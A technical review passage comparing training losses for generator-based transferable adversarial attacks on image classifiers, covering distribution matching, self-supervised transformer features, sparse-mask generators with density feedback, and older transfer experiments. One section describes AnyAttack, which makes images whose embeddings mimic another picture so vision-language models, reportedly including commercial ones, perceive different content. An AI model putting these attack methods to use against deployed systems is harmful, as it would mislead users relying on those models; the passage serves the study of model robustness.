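Pushing features away from their clean values makes a wrong answer likely but doesn't control which one. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) needed a loss that would make unseen models predict a chosen class. They argue that a target label reflects only one model's boundary around the class, so their generator learns from photographs of the class instead, such as photographs of fire trucks.

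Each training step draws a batch of ordinary images and a batch of target images. The generator alters the ordinary ones, and the source model processes both batches. If p is the softmax output for an altered image and q the output for the target image paired with it, the loss adds the KL divergence in both directions:

L = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)

averaged over the batch.

Because the pairing is random, the generator has no information about which fire truck its output will have to match, so the best result it can produce is a compromise between the outputs for the target images. With KL(q‖p) alone, that compromise would be exactly their average, which gives most of the probability to fire trucks and probably a little to similar vehicles. Like the full target distribution in Zhang and Wu's attack, this average is a softer target than a one-hot vector.

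When the source model is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, what Naseer and colleagues call features are its 1,000 class outputs. The loss is therefore still an output-space loss, and the generator still depends on the classifier's final layer. The loss becomes a feature-space loss only when the source model has no classification layer. They tested this case with MoCo, a network trained without labels, and the method still transferred better than GAP and the relativistic loss did with a source model trained with labels.

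They use both directions of the divergence because neither is symmetric. There is a second benefit, which they don't discuss. With respect to the altered image's logits, the slopes for class j are

KL(q‖p): pⱼ − qⱼ

KL(p‖q): pⱼ · (log(pⱼ/qⱼ) − KL(p‖q))

Suppose there are only two classes, and the source model assigns the dog class a probability of 0.999 for a clean dog photograph and 0.001 for a fire truck photograph. If the generator returns the dog photograph unchanged, the slope with respect to the dog logit is 0.998 for KL(q‖p) and only 0.014 for KL(p‖q). KL(q‖p) therefore provides nearly all the gradient that moves the generator away from an identity mapping. Unlike the gradient of the KL divergence discussed earlier, this gradient doesn't vanish at the identity mapping, because the loss compares the generator's output with an image of another class.

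### Augmentation and neighbourhood terms

The complete loss has three terms with equal weights:

L + L_aug + L_sim

To compute L_aug, Naseer and colleagues randomly rotate, crop, flip or recolour the source images before the generator alters them, then apply the same matching loss. They reason that an unseen model processes features differently from layer to layer, so patterns that survive these changes are more likely to survive in another network.

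L_sim compares relationships within each batch. One table holds the cosine similarity between the source model's outputs for every altered image and every altered augmented image, and a second holds the similarities among the target images. Softmax turns each row into probabilities, and the loss is again the KL divergence between the two tables in both directions. Clean photographs of many different classes resemble one another much less than photographs of fire trucks do, so an identity mapping should also score poorly on this term.

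Before clipping the generator's whole-image output to the perturbation limit, the method blurs it slightly with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter to remove fine-grained noise. This adds a smaller obstacle to copying, because the generator would have to sharpen the image beforehand to return an exact copy, much as Baluja and Fischer's perturbation generators had to undo a tanh. In the relativistic paper, the same smoothing raised success against one adversarially trained Inception v3 from 69.3% to 85.2% at a limit of 16, but lowered it against an ordinary ResNet-152 from 98.9% to 93.6%.

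The table gives the share of ImageNet validation images that each unseen model assigned to the target class, averaged over ten targets. The limit is again 16. This VGG-19 uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training.

| Source and unseen model | GAP | Relativistic method | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 | 16.2% | 16.3% | 45.8% |
| VGG-19 to ResNet-152 | 5.9% | 5.7% | 27.2% |
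| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 71.7% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 64.9% | 70.3% | 80.6% |

All three methods reached the target at least 96% of the time on the source models, so they again differ in how well their attacks transfer to other models. The difference is by far the largest when the source model is VGG-19, from which targeted attacks transfer poorly.

GAP and the relativistic method used neither augmentation nor smoothing, so the differences in the table reflect several changes at once. In an ablation, Naseer and colleagues added the components one at a time. The source model was ResNet-50, and the unseen model was a VGG-16 trained on photographs repainted in other textures, which makes it rely more on shape. With the matching loss alone, the success rate was more than double that of GAP or the relativistic method. Smoothing raised it further, augmentation produced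 another large increase, and the neighbourhood term added to that. The full method did better after one pass through the training images than the other two did after twenty.

In the results for individual targets, augmentation raised average success on an ordinary VGG-16 from 63.5% to 78.8%, and on the version trained on repainted photographs from 17.8% to 30.3%. The neighbourhood term also uses augmented images, so these gains may include part of its effect. The gains varied widely by target. On the ordinary VGG-16, success for hippopotamus rose from 43.9% to 94.9%, while success for grey owl rose only from 56.5% to 56.7%. Training through four ResNets at once raised the averages to 89.1% and 53.6%, so adding source networks helped more than augmentation did on the harder model.

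### Features learned without labels

A network trained to predict class labels may discard much of what an image contains, because each label reduces the image to one word. For this reason, *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trains DSVA through two networks that learned without labels.

Both networks, DINO and MAE, are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them. Every layer computes three vectors for each patch, called the query, the key and the value, and compares queries with keys to set how much attention each patch gives the others. DINO learns by comparing whole images and mainly captures shape and layout, while MAE learns to fill in hidden patches and captures more local texture. Wu and colleagues expected that a perturbation disrupting both networks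 would transfer better.

For each network, training lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and altered features:

L = cos(F(x) ⊙ γS, F(x′) ⊙ γS)

F(x) holds the keys from DINO or the queries from MAE, taken from the second-to-last layer. S is a saliency map that gives more weight to the patches that attract the most attention, γ is a constant set to 100, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. The final loss is the average of the two networks' losses.

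As written, γ has no effect, because multiplying both vectors by the same number leaves their cosine similarity unchanged. The saliency map matters only if the similarity is computed over all patches together, because its weights would cancel in the same way if each patch were compared separately.

An identity mapping gives a cosine similarity of 1, the worst possible score. Because 1 is the maximum of a smooth function, the gradient there is zero, as it is with squared distance. DSVA clips the output of a whole-image generator, so it relies on the same protection as Nakka and Salzmann's method.

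Wu and colleagues tested DSVA with a limit of 10 on twelve unseen models, including convolutional networks and transformers. The table shows the average fooling rates across these models for DSVA and BIA, an earlier generator that attacks intermediate features.

| Loss | Source model | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| BIA | Transformer trained with labels | 26.1% |
| Relativistic | Transformer trained with labels | 75.6% |
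| DSVA | DINO | 65.1% |
| DSVA | MAE | 66.4% |
| DSVA | DINO and MAE | 79.5% |

Using both networks is clearly better than using either alone, as the researchers predicted. The results give less support to the idea that features transfer better than outputs. With one source network, DSVA does about 10 points worse than the relativistic loss on a transformer trained with labels. It moves ahead only with two source networks, and even then the relativistic loss does better on two of the transformers, Swin and PiT. The results don't include a relativistic generator with two sources.

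BIA's low score shows how much a feature loss depends on the network that supplies the features. On the same transformer, the relativistic loss was almost three times as successful as BIA. Wu and colleagues observed that the attention maps of the transformer trained with labels were noisier and collapsed into uniform patterns in the deeper layers, which could explain why its features make poor targets. DSVA's lead is not settled. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower average for it than for both older losses.

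### Aiming for another image's embedding

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, has no fixed list of classes for an attack to target. Many such models convert an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator to make one image's embedding resemble another's. A model given a slightly altered landscape could then describe a different picture.

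The generator's input is the image it should imitate, not the image it will alter. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, turns the target image into an embedding z, and the generator turns z into a perturbation δ. The method adds δ to an unrelated photograph and passes the result through CLIP again, which gives the embedding z′. For a batch of n images, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log( e^(zᵢ·z′ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(zᵢ·z′ⱼ/τ) )

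where τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar pairs. The loss is low when each altered photograph is closer to its own target than the other altered photographs in the batch are. The researchers gradually lower τ during training and reuse each perturbation on several different photographs, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. The training images come from LAION-400M, a large collection from the web, and need no labels.

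If the generator adds nothing, the altered photographs are unrelated to their targets, so the loss is on average no better than log n, the value for random guessing. Its gradient is still generally nonzero, because the loss compares each photograph with a different image rather than with its own clean version. Adding the same perturbation for every target would also do no better than random guessing, so the loss discourages a single repeated pattern as well as an identity mapping.

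Without a limit on δ, the generator could also copy the target image over the photograph. *VisInject* (2026), which evaluates attacks on vision-language models and reuses AnyAttack's published generator, limits δ by clipping each of its values to between −16 and 16, on the 0 to 255 scale, before adding it to the photograph.

After this training, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the generator with one of two losses. The simpler one only raises the cosine similarity between z and z′. The other applies the batch comparison in both directions, from targets to altered photographs and back. The researchers also tested each loss with other image encoders alongside CLIP.

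The test is a search task over 1,000 images. The success score is the average rate at which the intended result appears in the top one, five or ten, when searching for captions by image and for images by caption. Both unseen models in the table are versions of CLIP that are larger or finer-grained than the one used in training.

| Fine-tuning loss | Extra encoders | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
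|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | No | 22.6 | 16.0 |
| Two-way comparison | No | 26.2 | 17.3 |
| Cosine | Yes | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Two-way comparison | Yes | 35.9 | 33.7 |

On the larger model, changing the loss adds only 1.3 points without the extra encoders, while adding the encoders to the two-way loss adds more than 16. With the encoders, changing the loss makes a difference of 6 to 10 points on the two models. In a separate task, judging how a picture relates to a sentence, adding encoders to the cosine loss raised accuracy at producing the attacker's answer from 17.5% to 44.8%. A per-image attack adapted from image classification reached 24.8%, better than the cosine loss without the encoders.

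Zhang and colleagues also report that their images affected commercial systems from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *VisInject* points out that an attacker using their method can choose the image that a model should perceive, but that the method has no built-in way to encode a particular phrase for the model to output.

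## Can the loss weights be set in advance, or must training adjust them?

A fixed weight is simple, but nobody knows how much a generator will change its images until training has finished. If the change turns out too large or too small, the attacker has to pick another weight and train again. Baluja and Fischer had to train a separate set of MNIST generators for each value of the weight β they tried. The attacker can instead measure the change during training and adjust the weight whenever the change is off target.

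Sparse generators, which alter only some of an image's pixels, are a convenient test of the two approaches because the amount of change can be measured by counting the altered pixels. The share of pixels that a perturbation alters is its density. A hard limit on this share is also more difficult to build in than the limit in GAP, because scaling a perturbation down makes its values smaller without changing how many pixels it alters. The number of altered pixels also has no useful gradient, since it changes only in jumps.

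### A mask and a set of values

He, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, introduced a sparse generator known as TSAA. It has two outputs. One is a set of values r, which says how much each pixel would change and stays within an L∞ limit. The other is a mask m, with a 1 for every pixel to change and a 0 for the rest. The perturbation is their product, δ = r ⊙ m, and the training loss is

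loss = L_adv + λ · ‖m‖₁ + λ_q · ‖ϱ − m‖₂

L_adv is again the Carlini-Wagner loss, applied to the correct class's lead in logits. The sparsity loss ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries. The network's raw mask, ϱ, has entries between 0 and 1, and the last term pushes each of them towards 0 or 1.

Rounding every entry of ϱ to 0 or 1 during training would block the gradient, so He and colleagues round each entry with a probability of one half, and the gradient passes only through the unrounded entries. After training, they round every entry. When they trained without any rounding, the fooling rate on the source model fell from 61.2% to 19.9%, because the generator had not been trained with rounded masks.

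The separate mask is just as important. When He and colleagues removed it and applied the sparsity loss to δ itself, the generator still altered 82.9% of the pixels, because the loss pushed values close to zero without making most of them exactly zero.

Two later attacks build on this design. *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) introduced EGS-TSSA, which confines the mask to the parts of an image that matter most to the source model. EGS-TSSA divides the image into squares, 8 by 8 pixels when the source model is ResNet-50, ranks them by the activations and gradients in one of the model's layers, and keeps the top 60%. GPG (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead pushes the values r toward perturbations that PGD produces for each class. All three attacks still rely on λ to control the density.

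### Why λ doesn't determine the density

L_adv is measured in logits, so λ is the number of logits that each altered pixel adds to the loss. If λ is 0.0001, altering a pixel lowers the total loss only if it narrows the gap between the logits by more than 0.0001. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, altering 10% of the pixels adds 0.5 to the loss, and altering all of them adds 5.0.

How many pixels are worth changing despite the penalty depends on the source model, on how far each pixel may change and on what the generator has learned so far. He and colleagues trained TSAA at four values of λ, with Inception v3 as the source model and an L∞ limit of 10. The last three columns give fooling rates.

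| λ | Density | Inception v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 39.3% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 90.5% |
| 0.00001 | 27.5% | 97.8% | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| 0.0001 | 14.5% | 87.7% | 45.3% | 50.4% |
| 0.0002 | 8.0% | 71.4% | 32.8% | 36.0% |

Raising λ tenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, roughly halves the density. Doubling it to 0.0002 nearly halves the density again. An attacker who wanted a density of 10% would have to train generators at both 0.0001 and 0.0002 to learn that λ should lie between them, and that range would hold only for these settings. When He and colleagues allowed pixels to take any value, TSAA fooled ResNet-50 on 63.8% of images while altering 0.46% of the pixels.

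A small error in density matters because it reduces transfer more than success on the source model. Between the first and last rows, the fooling rate falls by about a quarter on the source model but by about 60% on ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

### Starting with the weight at zero

Too strong a penalty can also make training fail. Ming and colleagues found that with a large λ, the sparsity loss reached exactly zero after several training iterations, which is the empty-mask failure mentioned earlier. A smaller λ left the perturbation too dense. In the *Supplementary Materials for “Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack”* (2024), they attribute the empty masks to an imbalance between the losses. The sparsity terms were so large that training mostly reduced the number of altered pixels, and the generator never learned where to place them.

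Their solution was to train in two stages. In the first, a warm-up, λ is zero and the generator learns to fool the classifier with no pixel penalty. In the second, λ is above zero.

The formula δ = r ⊙ m suggests why this helps. When the mask is empty, the chain rule multiplies the gradient for r by zero, so r stops changing. An unrounded mask entry still receives a gradient, but the entry grows only if altering that pixel would lower L_adv by more than λ. Early in training r is close to arbitrary, so few entries would grow. After a warm-up, r already contains an effective perturbation, and the penalty can make it sparser.

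A warm-up doesn't choose the later weight, though. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, trained fixed-weight versions of all three attacks with three epochs of warm-up, nine epochs at one λ and three epochs at a λ re-tuned by hand. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.) The source model was ResNet-50 and the target density was 10% every time, but the weights differed considerably:

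| Attack | λ for nine epochs | λ for the last three | Final density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | 0.0001 | 0.00021 | 11.7% |
| TSAA | 0.00015 | 0.0002 | 10.9% |
| EGS-TSSA | 0.00008 | 0.00002 | 10.2% |

GPG and TSAA needed a heavier weight at the end of training, while EGS-TSSA needed a lighter one. GPG's final weight was about ten times EGS-TSSA's, although both attacks had the same target density.

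### Density Feedback Control

Song and Jung's Density Feedback Control (DFC) replaces the hand-tuned stages with a rule that resets λ after every epoch. The generator's architecture and loss stay the same. After a two-epoch warm-up with λ at zero, each epoch proceeds as follows.

The generator trains for the whole epoch with one value of λ. Meanwhile, DFC records the density of the rounded masks and averages it over all the training images. This costs almost nothing, because training computes the masks anyway. DFC then expresses the average density ρ as an error relative to the target ρ*:

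e = (ρ − ρ*) / ρ*

The error changes a running quantity called the velocity, and the velocity changes λ:

v ← (1 − c) · v + κ · e

λ ← max(0, λ + v)

The gain κ sets the size of the adjustments. The damping c, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous adjustment to forget, so a smaller c means more momentum. The maximum in the last line keeps λ from going negative, because a negative weight would reward the generator for altering more pixels. Song and Jung set κ by rounding the starting weight λ₀ down to a power of ten, which leaves λ₀ and c for the user to choose.

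Two updates with their settings for GPG show how this works. The target is 10%, c is 0.5, and λ₀ and κ are both 0.0001. The velocity starts at zero. Suppose that the mean density in the first epoch after the warm-up is 30%, a figure invented for this example:

e = (30 − 10) / 10 = 2

v = 0.5 · 0 + 0.0001 · 2 = 0.0002

λ = 0.0001 + 0.0002 = 0.0003

The weight has tripled. Now suppose that the density drops to 8% in the next epoch:

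e = (8 − 10) / 10 = −0.2

v = 0.5 · 0.0002 − 0.0001 · 0.2 = 0.00008

λ = 0.0003 + 0.00008 = 0.00038

The density is now below the target, but λ still rises because half of the earlier velocity remains. With c = 1 there would be no momentum, and λ would have fallen to 0.00028.

Song and Jung's training runs behaved in this way. With c = 0.5, GPG's density fell to between 4% and 5% before recovering, and it reached 9.9% in epoch 11. With c = 1, it stayed within one percentage point of the target from epoch 8 on. With c = 0.25, it swung as high as 15.6% and ended at 12.6%, more than one percentage point from the target.

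The error can't go below −1, because density can't be negative, but for a target of 10% it can be as high as 9. DFC therefore tightens the penalty faster than it relaxes it.

### The link to Lagrange multipliers

The rule is closely related to a standard method for constrained optimisation. The attacker wants to minimise L_adv subject to ρ = ρ*. A Lagrange multiplier μ turns the constraint into an extra term in the loss:

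L_adv + μ · (ρ − ρ*)

Training adjusts the generator's weights to lower this sum and adjusts μ to raise it. Each step adds a multiple of ρ − ρ* to μ, so if the density is too high, μ grows until altering so many pixels no longer lowers the sum. With c = 1 and the clamp inactive, DFC is the same update with a step size of κ/ρ*.

Density is a count of rounded mask entries, so the generator can't be trained on its gradient. Training therefore updates the generator to minimise the smooth sparsity loss, but adjusts λ using the actual count. Because the two updates use slightly different quantities, the usual guarantees for Lagrange multipliers don't automatically apply.

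Ming and colleagues considered multipliers for EGS-TSSA but rejected them because, they say, alternating between generator and multiplier updates has convergence problems. They show no experiment to support this. They had two sparsity penalties to balance, one for single pixels and one for groups, and removed the second by keeping an exact number of groups. Song and Jung's runs partly support the concern, since the density oscillated with c = 0.25. But the version without momentum settled quickly, and its final success rate, averaged over ten unseen models, was 27.7%, compared with 27.8% for c = 0.5. The momentum term seems to do little except make the density oscillate more.

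### A collapse to zero density

Feedback can also cause the failure it is supposed to prevent. Song and Jung first used a λ₀ of 0.0001 for every attack. With TSAA, the density went to zero after the warm-up, and the generator lost what it had learned and ended as an identity mapping. After they lowered λ₀ to 0.00005, TSAA finished at a density of 9.99%.

They call 0.0001 the default, but it is GPG's default, not a value He and colleagues recommended for TSAA. That weight probably wasn't too large in itself, because the fixed-weight TSAA trained at 0.00015 with no reported collapse. The gain is a more likely cause. Since κ is λ₀ rounded down to a power of ten, halving λ₀ cut κ tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.00001.

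Suppose TSAA's mean density was 60% in the first epoch after the warm-up, so the error was 5. λ would jump from 0.0001 to 0.0006 with the original settings, but only rise from 0.00005 to 0.0001 with the lower ones. If the jump to 0.0006 emptied the mask, the error would be −1 in every later epoch. With the original settings and c = 0.5, λ would then take another seven epochs to return to zero, which is more than half of the time left in a 15-epoch run.

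Song and Jung don't report how λ changed in the failed run, and they don't test κ separately from λ₀. Their shorter warm-up may have contributed to the failure. DFC still needed tuning, since one of the three attacks took a second attempt at choosing the starting weight.

### Results on unseen classifiers

Song and Jung trained all the generators on ImageNet through ResNet-50, with an L∞ limit of 10. They tested the generators on ten unseen models (five convolutional networks and five transformers) and counted only images that each model had classified correctly before the attack. The DFC versions use c = 0.5.

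| Attack | Density | Convolutional models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPG, fixed weights | 11.69% | 32.99% | 9.08% |
| GPG with DFC | 10.82% | 42.09% | 13.45% |
| TSAA, fixed weights | 10.86% | 25.23% | 7.48% |
| TSAA with DFC | 9.99% | 40.83% | 12.65% |
| EGS-TSSA, fixed weights | 10.22% | 29.24% | 8.87% |
| EGS-TSSA with DFC | 10.89% | 29.54% | 8.47% |

All three DFC versions ended within one percentage point of the target density. GPG and TSAA also had substantially higher mean success while altering slightly fewer pixels. EGS-TSSA barely improved on convolutional networks and did slightly worse on transformers.

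The results behind these averages varied widely between networks. TSAA's success rate rose from 32.3% to 75.3% on Wide ResNet-50, a close relative of the source model, and from 28.7% to 59.1% on DenseNet-161. GPG also made its largest gains on these two networks. On the other three convolutional networks, GPG's average changed little, from 24.8% to 24.6%, and TSAA's rose from 21.7% to 23.2%. Both attacks became less successful on Inception v3, VGG-16 and the transformer Swin-T, and GPG also became less successful on the transformer Twins-S. DFC therefore reliably produced the density that Song and Jung asked for, but its effect on transfer depended heavily on the unseen model.

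The experiments cover only one source model, one dataset and one target density. Song and Jung traced GPG's training from a single seed, and the GPG figures in the table come from the end of those runs. In the last three epochs, the average success rate over all ten models ranged from 27.4% to 29.8% with DFC and from 19.9% to 21.0% with fixed weights. The gap between the two methods is larger than these fluctuations, but results could vary more between full training runs.

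### Why relaxing the penalty might improve transfer

Hitting a target density more accurately would not by itself make an attack transfer better. Song and Jung trace the improvement to the later epochs, when DFC lowers λ and the density climbs back towards 10%. Between epochs 6 and 11, GPG's density rose from 4.2% to 9.9% with c = 0.5, and its average success rate rose from 17.1% to 27.1%. In epoch 11, the fixed-weight version altered more pixels (15.3%) but succeeded less often (23.2%). Its density then had to fall to reach the target, and the heavier weight in epoch 13 reduced its success rate from 24.7% to 19.9%.

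Song and Jung also looked at which pixels the generators stopped altering. Between one epoch and the next, GPG dropped 31% to 44% of its altered pixels under fixed weights, and 35% to 66% with DFC. Song and Jung then compared restoring the dropped pixels with adding the same number of random ones. In the middle epochs under fixed weights, restoring the dropped pixels improved the success rate by 5.9 percentage points more than adding random ones. For DFC, with c at 0.5 or 1 and the density near its target, the difference was 3.5 points. The generator therefore dropped useful pixels in both cases, but those it dropped under fixed weights were more useful.

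This supports the idea that a generator chooses better pixels when it can add some back, but it doesn't establish that the feedback is needed. A fixed schedule that copied the λ values from a finished DFC run might do equally well, though Song and Jung don't test this. If it did, the advantage of feedback would only be that it finds a good schedule in one run.

EGS-TSSA is an exception, because its generator can't add pixels outside the regions that are important to the source model. Song and Jung tested its perturbations before and after applying this restriction, with recently dropped pixels restored. Before the restriction, the DFC version fooled the unseen models 25.4% of the time and the fixed-weight version 22.4%. Afterwards, the rates fell to 16.7% and 17.2%. DFC had improved the perturbation only outside the permitted regions.

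With fixed weights, the same restriction raised TSAA's success on convolutional networks from 25.2% to 29.2%. A component that compensates for a badly chosen weight can evidently lower success once training adjusts that weight.

### One weight for every image

DFC controls only the average density of the perturbations, so a generator can meet a 10% target by altering 5% of one image and 15% of another. An attacker with a strict 10% limit for each image would have to discard the second perturbation. With fixed weights, more than 60% of GPG's and TSAA's perturbations exceeded 10% density.

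Per-image attacks don't have this problem. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) also splits the perturbation into values and a mask, but after each step it projects the mask so that it selects no more than the allowed number of pixels, so there is no sparsity weight to tune. In the next table, an attack counts as successful only if it also stays within this limit. The results are averages over all ten unseen models, and those for Sparse-PGD are from the better of the two versions that Song and Jung tested.

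| Attack | Limit of 10% per image | Limit of 12% per image |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD | 13.60% | 14.81% |
| GPG, fixed weights | 7.95% | 13.51% |
| GPG with DFC | 13.74% | 19.63% |
| TSAA, fixed weights | 6.41% | 11.41% |
| TSAA with DFC | 15.72% | 22.19% |
| EGS-TSSA, fixed weights | 9.48% | 13.43% |
| EGS-TSSA with DFC | 8.96% | 13.30% |

The fixed-weight generators do worse than *Sparse-PGD* at both limits, although they transfer better when only the average is considered. With DFC, TSAA moves clearly ahead, but GPG's lead at the stricter limit is too small to be meaningful.

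Part of this improvement comes from having more images within the limit. For TSAA at 10%, Song and Jung attribute 3.8 of the 9.3 points gained to the additional images and 5.5 to fooling the model more often on the same images. On images that were within the limit both with and without DFC, TSAA's success rate rose from 18.8% to 32.0%.

Song and Jung suggest controlling a high percentile of the densities instead of the mean, so that fewer images exceed the limit. A generator could also keep only the highest-scoring 10% of its mask entries for each image, as a per-image attack might, but Song and Jung don't compare DFC with this simpler method. The simpler method might not work well with existing generators, because training pushes the mask scores towards 0 or 1, which leaves little basis for ranking them.

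The same feedback rule could set β in Baluja and Fischer's loss. After each epoch, it would measure the average distance between the altered and clean images, then raise or lower β to bring that distance to a chosen value. This would save the trial runs, but β would still be the same for easy and hard images. AdvGAN's hinge penalty varies by image, but the attacker still has to choose its weight.

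## Which losses fool classifiers the generator never saw?

A generator learns from the gradients of its source model, and this training doesn't guarantee that its images will fool any other classifier. The most useful evidence on transfer comes from experiments that change only the loss or only the set of source models, though few isolate either one completely. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used classifiers that are now outdated, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest.

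### Baluja and Fischer's MNIST test

Baluja and Fischer trained five MNIST classifiers on the same digits, trained a generator against one of them (the source model), and tested it on the other four. It succeeded 82.5% of the time on the source model, but only 15.7%, 16.1%, 7.7% and 28.9% of the time on the unseen models. They caption these results as the plain convolutional generator's, but the source-model figures match those they report elsewhere for the convolutional generator with enlargement at β = 0.005, so the results probably come from that design.

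The 15.7% is for a classifier with the same architecture as the source model but different random initial weights, so sharing an architecture was evidently not enough for the attack to transfer.

Baluja and Fischer then trained a generator through three of the classifiers at once, with an output-space loss for each and a single distance penalty. They held out the other two classifiers. The first has the source model's architecture, and the second has only one convolutional layer.

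| Source models | β | Original source model | Unseen, same architecture | Unseen, one convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.005 | 82.5% | 15.7% | 28.9% |
| Three | 0.010 | 89.9% | 37.9% | 70.2% |
| Three | 0.005 | 93.6% | 34.7% | 64.1% |

Success on both unseen models more than doubled. Some of this gain could come from the weighting. If the loss simply adds three output terms to one distance penalty, the penalty counts for about a third as much as before, which would also explain why success on the original source model rose.

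The last two rows make it less likely that weaker weighting explains the better transfer. Halving β from 0.010 to 0.005 should allow larger changes to the image, and it did raise success on the source model, but success on the unseen models fell by 3 and 6 percentage points. The variety of source models is therefore the more likely explanation, although differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

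Most of the improved generator's images fooled all three source models, but most still fooled only one of the two unseen models.

### The CAAD 2018 attack

Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, adapted Baluja and Fischer's generator for an untargeted attack competition. (This is not the group that introduced MI-FGSM.) They dropped the input-space loss, limited each pixel's change to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and trained generators through Inception v3 with two different losses.

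The first is a prediction-margin loss. If p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest probabilities for the altered image, the loss is

- p₁ − p₂ if the original class is in first place
- p₂ − p₁ if another class is in first place

Training lowers this value, first by reducing the original class's lead. Once another class is ahead, training increases that class's lead, and the loss approaches its minimum of −1. The generator can therefore keep lowering the loss after it has fooled the source model.

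The second is a feature loss,

1 − ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖₁

where h is the source model's last feature map before its final average-pooling layer. Lowering this loss pushes the clean and altered features apart.

The researchers also trained each generator with and without random noise added to the altered image before it reached the classifier. The table gives fooling rates. Five of the unseen models had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training.

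| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Five ordinary models | Two adversarially trained models | All seven unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99% | 38.6% | 12.0% | 31% |
| Feature loss, no noise | 91% | 60.6% | 27.5% | 51% |
| Feature loss, noise | 91% | 66.0% | 29.5% | 55% |
| Margin loss, no noise | 98% | 93.8% | 52.5% | 82% |
| Margin loss, noise | 97% | 93.8% | 81.5% | 90% |

The margin loss transfers far better than the feature loss. Noise raises the margin loss's overall average from 82% to 90%, but all the improvement comes from the two adversarially trained models. Dong and colleagues also tried combining noise with a small filter network, but the combination did no better overall than using neither.

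These rates depend on the images reaching the classifier at their original size. Classifiers often expect different input sizes, so the researchers fine-tuned all of theirs to accept 299-by-299-pixel images. In another test, they enlarged the altered images to 399 pixels, reduced them to 199 and returned them to 299. The margin generator's fooling rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 fell from 93% to 34%, while MI-FGSM's fell from 38% to 25%. On the source model, MI-FGSM now had the higher rate, at 63% against the margin generator's 54%.

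Shrinking an image removes fine detail, so the generator's perturbation probably relied on fine patterns more than MI-FGSM's did. The paper gives no rate for resized clean images, so resizing alone may also have changed some labels.

The margin generator also needed a fairly large perturbation limit. With limits of 2 to 6, it did poorly even on the source model, and it beat MI-FGSM on Inception-ResNet-v2 only when the limit was above 8. The researchers trained generators at limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 and clipped the perturbations to get the values in between, which may have hurt the generator at some of the smaller limits.

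### Why the feature loss did badly

These results seem to contradict those of Nakka and Salzmann, whose feature loss transferred better on average than two output-space losses, including when Inception v3 was the source model. But the two studies' feature losses have little in common except that both compare clean and altered activations.

The layer attacked is probably the most important difference. Nakka and Salzmann attacked a middle layer and found that attacks on the last layers transferred poorly. The CAAD attack used the last feature map. Wu and colleagues saw a similar drop in 2025 when they attacked transformers trained without labels. Transfer improved with depth up to the second-to-last layer and then fell at the last.

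Average pooling creates a further problem at the last feature map. Later layers receive only each channel's average, so moving activations from one part of the image to another changes the feature loss but not the source model's output. Suppose a channel has the values 2, 2, 0 and 0 at four positions, and the generator changes them to 0, 0, 2 and 2. The L1 distance is 8, but the average is still 1. So a generator can lower this loss substantially without moving the image towards a different label. This may be why the feature loss was weaker even on the source model, where it reached 91% and the margin loss reached 98%.

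Nakka and Salzmann also used a different distance measure, squared distance, under which changing one activation by 10 counts as much as changing 100 activations by 1. Under the L1 distance, it counts only as much as changing 10 activations by 1. Squared distance therefore favours large disruptions to a few features, and their perturbations did strongly affect a small number of filters.

The CAAD attack used an L∞ limit of 16, while Nakka and Salzmann used 10. The two groups also compared their feature losses with different output-space losses. Nobody seems to have tested the margin loss against a mid-layer feature loss with the same generator and budget, so the CAAD result is evidence against one particular feature loss but provides little evidence about feature losses in general.

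### How far past the boundary to push

Another model may still correctly classify an image that only just crosses the source model's decision boundary. An attacker can allow for this by crafting the image so that the source model is more confident in its mistake.

TREMBA, the attack that Huang and Zhang introduced in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, has an explicit setting for this. If z holds the altered image's logits and y is the correct class, the untargeted loss is

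max(z_y − largest other logit, −κ)

With κ = 0, the loss stops falling as soon as a wrong class has the highest logit, as AdvGAN's does. With κ = 20, it keeps falling until that class leads by 20 logits. Suppose an unseen model changes its prediction only once the source model's wrong class leads by 12 logits. Training with κ = 20 still pushes the generator toward that lead after the source model is fooled, whereas training with κ = 0 does not.

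Huang and Zhang set κ to 200, a margin so large that training may never reach it. They write that "all large κ will work well" but report no tests of other values. They rely on earlier work with the Carlini-Wagner attack for the claim that a larger margin improves transfer. Under a distance penalty, a larger margin would increase the penalty because it would require a larger change to the image. TREMBA instead limits the perturbation with tanh, so a larger margin adds no penalty within that limit.

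TREMBA's results don't isolate the effect of the margin either. Its generator compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and turns the embedding into a perturbation. If the first perturbation fails, the attacker queries the unseen model and uses the outputs to adjust the embedding. Untargeted ImageNet attacks with a perturbation limit of about 8 took an average of 61 to 183 queries, depending on the model. These averages combine images whose first perturbation succeeded with images that needed a long search.

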